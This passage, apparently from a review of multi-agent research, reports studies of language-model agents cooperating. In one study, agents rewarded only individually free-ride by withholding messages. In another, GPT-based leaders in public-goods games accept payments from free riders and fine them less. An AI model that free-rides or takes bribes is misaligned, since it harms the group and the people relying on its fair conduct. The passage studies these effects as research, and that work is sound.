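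When every agent received the same reward for the group's success, the groups solved 93% of the problems. Most groups settled on having each agent send its number to everyone once. When the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own answer, the success rate was 13%. More and more agents read their messages before sending anything, and many eventually stopped sending. An agent that sends its number helps only the others, and the tokens it uses slightly reduce its own reward for a correct answer. Each agent therefore does better by waiting, but nobody can complete the list if they all wait.

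The agents had almost no way to deter free riding. They could choose whom to message, so an agent could refuse to send its number to anyone that had not sent one first. But one agent has to send first, and an agent that has already received the others' numbers gains nothing by replying. The agents also got new names for every problem, so they could not refuse to help a free rider next time. A mailbox that showed messages only to agents that had sent their own number would remove the temptation to free ride, much as the order of messages does in CAOS.

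In a second task, the agents searched separate copies of a maze with 27 end rooms, one of which was the exit. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can find the exit by itself, so reports from the others help it earn its own reward. That explains why agents read messages, but it explains less well why they keep sending them. The maze agents, unlike those in the number task, had started from demonstrations that included messages, so some of the sharing may have been a habit that training never removed. The researchers also trained each version only once.

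### Leaders who take bribes

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports on 4,320 games played by groups of language-model agents, using GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In each of 15 rounds, five players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gave each player 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game. The group's way of punishing free riders depended on one player, the leader, who could fine the others.

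In some games, players could also offer payments to one another, including the leader. Other games added a scripted free rider that never contributed and offered the leader 1 point per round. Baltaji and Varshney ran each version with and without a public record of contributions, fines and offers to the leader. The table gives the group's average earnings per round when the leader's only instruction was to maximise its own payoff. Without fines, and averaged over the three rates of return, a group would earn 50 if nobody contributed and 125 if everybody contributed everything.

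| Version | GPT, no public record | GPT, public record | Claude, no public record | Claude, public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fines only | 92.5 | 98.4 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| Fines and payments | 84.7 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Fines, payments and a scripted free rider | 72.2 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 58.0 |

Payments undermined the threat of fines in the GPT groups. Without a public record, leaders fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 if they did. At the middle rate of return, a player gains 5 points by keeping its 10 points instead of contributing them. A fine of 7.7 is enough to deter this, but a fine of 1.8 plus a small payment is not. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first were also more lenient towards free riders that offered payments, fining them 0.7 points instead of 2.3.

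Claude players rarely offered bribes, but when payments were possible, leaders in their groups that maximised their own payoff imposed about a quarter more in fines without a public record than with one, and members contributed less. Fines destroy points, so a leader that punishes too much can leave the group worse off even if it punishes the right players.

The public record had mixed effects when there was no scripted free rider. It lowered earnings by 7% in GPT groups with self-interested leaders and raised them by 9% in Claude groups whose leaders put the group first. With a scripted free rider, the record lowered earnings in nearly every case. In the GPT groups in the table, adding the free rider reduced earnings by 15% without a public record and 22% with one. The other players' reactions and the fines accounted for about 2 percentage points of the loss without the record and 12 with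 it, and the rest came from the free rider's missing contributions.

Members could not expel the free rider, leave the group or replace the leader, so their only fallback was to contribute less, which hurt everyone. The public record gave them more reason to do so, but this could not deter the free rider, which was scripted and could not respond to threats. It is also unclear whether the members were punishing the free rider, protecting themselves or copying it. Baltaji and Varshney propose separating the effect of seeing other members' actions from the effect of seeing the leader's.
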